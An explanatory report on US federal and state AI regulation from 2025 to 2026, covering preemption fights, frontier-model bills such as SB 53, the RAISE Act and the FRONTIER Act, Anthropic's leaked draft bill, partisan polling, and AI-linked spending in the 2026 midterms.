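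The vote greatly overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Transformer names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who had rebelled. With Blackburn and the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they had 51 votes, enough to remove the provision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network recalled that "Everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." Once the moratorium was certain to lose, a senator who liked it gained nothing by defending it and risked looking like a friend of Big Tech. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The Senate was probably split much more evenly than the vote suggests, which explains why supporters of preemption kept trying.

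### The executive order and the White House framework

That November, Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to another bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but could not get enough support. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead.

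A president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. The order therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some of their broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to look for ways to use their existing powers to override state rules, and the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as one that might force models to give false answers.

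The legal basis for such lawsuits is weak. The government would have to show that a state law conflicts with a federal one or violates the Constitution, for example by interfering too much with interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such an argument against California's rules on pork, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though Congress could. The privacy group EPIC agrees. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order.

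The order may have had more influence as a threat. A legislature with a small budget has to consider the cost of a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money before it passes anything. The administration also pressured Republicans. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed an AI transparency bill by a Republican colleague, Doug Fiefia.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a short framework with the recommendations the order had called for. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their control over where companies build data centres, and their rules for their own use of AI. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

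AI-risk advocates saw the proposal as close to another moratorium. The White House wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop and release their most capable models, as SB 53 does, and its framework offered no comparable federal duty. But the framework had no legal force of its own, so any preemption still depended on Congress.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two best-known state laws on frontier models survived all of this. California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first law of its kind in the country. Anthropic published its compliance plan, which covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, about two weeks before the law took effect.

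New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. The final law drops the ban on release, follows SB 53 closely and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

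New York's RAISE Act appears to have drawn more Republican support than California's SB 53. California's Senate, with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, which suggests a division mostly along party lines, though the totals alone cannot prove it. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held only 41 seats in that Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. They were willing to support a strict frontier-model bill, which Hochul later weakened, in a state where their party had little power to stop it.

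Hochul's changes also undercut the complaint that state regulation would create fifty conflicting sets of rules, because New York copied much of California's law without any order from Washington. But states can still diverge later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expected stronger state laws soon, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into computer systems.

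### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The most developed federal bill was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Obernolte presented it as "a clear federal framework" that would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks.

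The draft was easier to defend than the 2025 moratorium because states could still have regulated many uses of AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also have subjected the largest developers to audits twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates still objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an AI-safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Democrats' problem was partly tactical. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party divided over whether to compromise with Republicans or hold out for sweeping regulation. Holding out looked better if the party expected to win the midterms.

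On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements, which include risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, would grow with the size of the developer. Hashim notes that the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not child-safety laws. An AI-risk advocate could accept that exchange, since SB 53 does not require independent audits, but someone who cares more about biased hiring software gains little from the audits.

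In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on the talks in September. The bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to court challenge, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Cruz had opposed almost every general rule on AI, so joining talks about blocking models was a considerable change for him. He said his concern was catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is much narrower than what Klobuchar's party wants to regulate.

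### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

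The thresholds in Anthropic's draft come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters a developer has to plan for, long before one is likely. The draft would instead require officials to show that such a disaster was imminent before they could act. If a published model could help somebody make a pathogen, the danger might become imminent only after copies of the model had spread too widely to recall.

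Safety advocates also objected to how Anthropic's draft dealt with evaluators and court orders. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would also require the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

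Hashim found that the draft would have overridden the same state frontier laws as the FRONTIER Act. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to restrict a frontier model than under existing law. The Commerce Department could not have raised the standards later, so if the rules proved too weak, only Congress could have changed them, and Congress had taken years to pass any.

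Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because four months earlier a letter from the Commerce Department had led it to switch off its newest models for everyone. A court hearing would protect any developer from that kind of treatment, and EFF has asked for similar safeguards. But a law can require a court's approval without also requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe or preventing regulators from updating their standards. Those two provisions protect the company from justified intervention as well as vindictive intervention.

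Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's existing proposals, shared with a small number of congressional offices, and said it left out some of what the company wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. His reading is fair, because negotiators seldom produce a stricter law than the industry's safety-minded member has asked for. The episode also embarrassed advocates who had defended Anthropic against the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks had accused the company of seeking heavy regulation to hurt its rivals, but this draft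 would have made Anthropic itself harder to regulate.

### Preemption after the midterms

No federal law preempted state AI laws in early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January. Pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would lapse unless the outgoing Congress passed them before then. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the election result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thought it could lead to a federal standard.

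In preparation for the new Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, which gives conservatives a federalist reason to support a federal safety law.

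| Proposal | Federal duties for frontier developers | Effect on state frontier-model laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Suspended for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None comparable to SB 53 | Barred |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk plans, audits by approved evaluators, incident reports | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Checks by self-certified evaluators, incident reports | Overridden, and states could not suspend models |
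| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety plans, outside checks, incident reports | States could go further |

Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opportunity for light regulation that addresses the main concerns. A Democratic majority can stop another moratorium, but it probably cannot enact strict rules without offering the president something, and his most persistent request has been preemption. A bargain might therefore look more like the FRONTIER Act than the SAFE AI Act. Democrats can wait for good terms because, without a deal, SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect in January.

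## Is AI regulation becoming a party issue?

Any federal bargain on AI will need votes from both parties, which will be harder to find if Americans come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, as many now see climate policy. Before ChatGPT, state legislators split along party lines over some uses of AI but much less over whether to regulate it, and voters of both parties still support most safety measures. But the 2026 elections gave Democrats a reason to claim the issue.

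### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, political scientists emailed questions about AI to 7,355 state legislators, nearly all in the country. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the answers of the 129 legislative offices in 44 states that took part. About two-thirds said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties also had similar worries about social and ethical risks, but disagreed about the police, the military and the role of government.

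| Share of state legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Saw more risk than benefit in personalised recommendations, such as those on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Saw more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
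| Saw more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The large gaps are therefore probably real, but the small ones don't prove that the parties agreed. Only about 2 percent of the legislators responded, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

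The four case studies help explain the numbers. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, originally wanted to require proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents called the danger of bias theoretical and said cash bail was the real injustice. Chaney dropped the requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed that version unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release people without bail, had helped draft the bill.

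Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. It included no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado passed an AI law on a party-line vote in 2021 and a stricter one with some Republican support in 2022. The first dealt with racial discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Insurance and business groups testified on one side, and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organisations on the other. The second paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses testified against it, and some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance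 bill voted for it.

From these cases Jacobson and colleagues derive four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties disliked secret software, but a debate about racial bias revived an older argument.
- **The policy tool.** Notices and consent forms divided legislators less than reporting duties or formal regulation.
- **The people who take part.** Both parties were willing to hear academics on ethical questions, whereas Republicans gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did.
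- **The existing area of policy.** A bill about police use of AI inherits the parties' quarrel over policing. Colorado's sponsors softened that quarrel by including schools.

The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they cannot say how often partisanship kills an AI bill. They also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". For example, a Republican may accept a disclosure rule to avoid stricter regulation, while a Democrat may accept it as a first step towards stricter regulation.

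### The four triggers since 2023

The parties had no settled positions on catastrophic risk, which may be why the RAISE Act won Republican votes in New York. Measures against discrimination by AI drew Republican opposition instead. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered both subjects, and he later attacked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. An advocate who wants Republican votes for a frontier-model bill therefore has a reason to leave discrimination out, though the bill may then lose the support of civil-rights groups.

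SB 53's requirements to publish plans and report incidents resemble the mild measures that once passed easily. Bernie Sanders's proposal for a new federal department is much more likely to divide the parties. But Steve Bannon wants to require approval before release, which is stricter than what many Democrats propose. Republican populists evidently don't object to every strong rule, particularly if their own president would enforce it.

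Lobbying has changed the most. Clearview AI, a young firm with little political experience, was the only company to testify against Colorado's facial-recognition bill, though a security-industry association also did. By 2025, AI investors had a super PAC network backed by $100 million. Businesses that AI threatens can still move Republicans towards regulation, as the bail industry did in Idaho. Tennessee's musicians are a more recent example, and help explain why Marsha Blackburn fought the moratorium.

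Data centres have tied AI to the price of electricity, which opposition candidates can blame on whoever is in power. In November 2025 Abigail Spanberger was elected governor of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the power grid. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey with a similar message, and two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets Georgia's electricity rates, as Fortune (2025) reported. These candidates could benefit from anger at AI companies without taking a position on superintelligence.

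### What voters say

The advocacy group AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters for a report called *The AI Safety Majority*. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, gives these results:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed off switch" | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| "Congress address loss of control" | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| "Don't build until controllable" | 84% | 83% | 1 |
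| Regulatory guardrails for the industry | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| "Mandatory pre-release safety tests" | 72% | 72% | 0 |

These are Cawley's short labels for the questions, and an advocacy group's full wording might have made it easier for respondents to agree. The results still resemble those of AIPI's joint poll on SB 1047, in which most voters in both parties favoured the bill.

A five-point gap in such a poll may not mean anything. Suppose the sample contained 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, with the rest independents. The margin of error for the gap on the off switch would then be

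1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The observed gap of five points is about the same size, so the true gap could be close to zero or close to ten. Pollsters usually also weight their samples to match the population, which tends to widen the margin.

Other polls have found larger gaps. Penta's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by a consultancy that advises companies, collects five of them:

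- 11 points on a national moratorium on data centres, which 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans supported in a Heatmap News poll.
- 11 points on who is to blame for rising electricity costs (Pew Research Center).
- 12 points on requiring a safety review before the release of new models (AIPI).
- 13 points on trust in government to regulate AI (Pew).
- 14 points on worry about losing one's own job (Reuters/Ipsos).

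With 400 people from each party, the margin of error for the data-centre gap would be nearly seven points, so the 11-point gap is probably real. Even so, majorities in both parties are on the same side. Penta argues that the parties are closer on physical questions, such as where to build a data centre, than on abstract ones, such as whom to trust. Its own figures hardly support that, because polls of ordinary size can't distinguish an 11-point gap from a 14-point one.

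AIPI found a 12-point partisan gap on safety reviews before release in one poll, but no gap on mandatory tests before release in another. Chance and timing may explain some of the difference. Wording may also matter, since respondents could think of a "test" as something engineers do and a "review" as something officials do.

### Costs and agencies

A guaranteed off switch seems to have no drawbacks, so a respondent has little reason to oppose it. If the pollster adds that safety rules might delay a new medicine or drive small companies out of business, respondents have to weigh safety against those harms, and some will change their minds. People in both parties may do so, in which case support falls without becoming more partisan. Such differences in question wording help explain why the polls on SB 1047 disagreed so widely.

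Questions that name an agency are more likely to split respondents by party. Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. In 2026 Donald Trump's appointees run the Commerce Department, so a Democrat who wants AI models tested may still oppose giving the department that power. A Republican may trust Trump but dislike creating an office that the next Democratic president will inherit. The legislators' 31-point disagreement over government capacity suggests how large this effect could be, though politicians usually have firmer party loyalties than voters do. A pollster could measure the effect by asking half of a sample about safety tests and the other half about the same tests run by a named department.

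Few voters seem to have thought much about these choices. In March 2026, 57 percent of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen faster than any other issue (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). People with weak opinions on an issue often adopt their party's position once it has one, so today's agreement may not last.

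### Seven countries, Britain and the European Union

An international survey also found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents in their support for AI regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries. It was higher among older, richer and better-educated people, and among those who thought AI was risky.

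In an experiment, the researchers also asked each person to choose from pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features, and ideology again made no difference.

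The finding on ideology combines all seven countries, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so a modest divide in the United States might not show up in it. Calling oneself left-wing also isn't the same as voting for a party. The proposals referred only to "government", without naming an agency or a cost. The study is good evidence that wanting AI regulated isn't inherently left-wing, but weaker evidence about how Republicans and Democrats would react to a particular bill.

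European parties have divided less over AI than American politicians have. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and founded a state institute to test models. The Labour government that replaced it kept the institute but repeatedly delayed a promised bill to set binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. British parties now disagree more openly about social media. The Conservatives passed the Online Safety Act and Labour enforces it, while the populist party Reform UK has promised to repeal it.

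A social democrat and a liberal led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The hardest dispute, over general-purpose models, was between countries. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. France's government was centrist, Germany's centre-left and Italy's right-wing, but France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. Most European politicians also govern in coalitions, so they usually need votes from more than one party. American politicians have to win two-party contests, and AI companies and investors put money into some of those contests in 2026.

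### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Leading the Future started in August 2025 to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backed it.

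The network claimed in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount at just over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges or money held by affiliates that don't file with the election commission.

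Public First was founded a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections. The gift can still support campaigning indirectly, because covering the group's other costs frees other donations for it. The non-profit doesn't publish its donors, though its co-leader Brad Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

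Smaller groups represented other factions, although populist conservatives had no comparable fund. Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance with backing from technology workers (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), and it campaigned for stronger regulation. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had the same aim. The Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans, and one of its advertisements promoted AI while warning that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

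The groups' advertisements often had little to do with AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 promoting a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior", and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups told Democratic primary voters that the candidates they backed would stand up to Trump (Fortune, 2026). A win for such a candidate is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

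### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, where the June 2026 Democratic primary effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent about $19 million for him, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First.

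Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He had promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but still got a congressman who wants regulation. Public First spent more and lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

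The industry may have wanted to discourage other politicians from regulating AI, whether or not it won the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". A state legislator who reads that an AI bill drew $8 million in attack ads may decide to write bills on other subjects. But the same legislator will also have read that AI-safety groups spent more than twice as much defending Bores.

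Republicans who challenged the industry could win too. Doug Fiefia, whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for Utah's state Senate and won in June (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

### Wins and losses in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The day after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, went through the competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. Nine of the decided races involved AI groups. Democrats won eight of them, and a Republican held the ninth against an independent. These are the seven with the largest sums:

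| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
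| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Pete Ricketts |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
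| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the candidate's backers do. Republicans lost with Leading the Future's support and with Public First's. A few contests were between two kinds of Democrat. Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive, according to *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article by two left-wing campaigners.

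Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats where one candidate was almost certain to win. A group that spends this way can report a high success rate without having changed anything. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as their model, won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

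### How much the AI groups spent

Published totals for the election differ by a factor of more than three, largely because the $250 million in White's headline combines cryptocurrency and AI groups. About $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency, leaving some $80 million for AI. Stan, citing White's tracker, gives a similar figure of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, while Gage gives $72.3 million for AI groups alone. The remaining difference of about $7 million probably comes from different closing dates or differences in which groups were counted.

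These totals exclude state races, for which Meta-funded super PACs had $65 million (Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). They also exclude unspent money, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

By late June, groups that favour safety rules had outspent industry groups that favour lighter regulation, by nearly $28 million to about $22 million, mainly because of the Bores race. AI groups accounted for only about 2 percent of outside spending on the congressional races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts at $3.69 billion.

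### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, through 41 local measures in ten states. The industry lost 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Five others, including Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky, banned all data centres.

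Several of these towns are in counties that Trump won easily in 2024, so the votes cannot have come from Democrats alone. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, far more than the share who are Democrats.

The ballots are less informative about views on AI itself, because residents were voting about noise, water, farmland and electricity bills. Somebody who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion on whether a model could help make a pathogen, and might use a chatbot every day. A measure usually gets on a local ballot because residents are already angry about a project, so these 41 places were probably also more hostile to data centres than average.

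Voters in both parties disliked data centres, but Democratic candidates campaigned on the issue more. Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his seat. James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that one research group expects to cost the state $3.3 billion. The state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Republicans such as Ron DeSantis make similar complaints, but the Republican president wanted the data centres built.

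### The trouble with a Democratic wave

Many commentators concluded that voters had punished the AI industry. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. It may well have done, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and in 2026 Republicans also lost in places where AI groups had spent nothing. Rich donors with other interests did badly too. Gioino (2026) recounts in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

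Suppose a Republican starts four points ahead, a national swing moves every race six points towards the Democrats, and AI-funded advertisements win her one point. She loses by one point, so the advertisements look like a waste of money even though they helped her. In the same election, a group that attacks a vulnerable Republican looks effective even if nobody watches its advertisements. Public First's victory in Colorado could be an example.

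Researchers would normally compare races that received AI money with similar races that did not. That is difficult here because the groups chose their races deliberately, preferring sure winners or candidates in trouble, and because few races were competitive. Cryptocurrency groups were also spending in some of the competitive races.

Polls also leave it unclear how much AI influences votes. According to *In These Times*, 56 percent of respondents told the *Wall Street Journal* that data centres were a key issue in their vote for Congress, whereas AI had come 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey earlier in the year. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, but rank it lower when they have to compare it with inflation or healthcare. Electricity bills are also a more immediate concern than AI in general.

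Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). If Democrats believe that attacking AI companies won them seats, they will probably do it again in 2028, and Republicans who share their worries may find it harder to vote with them.
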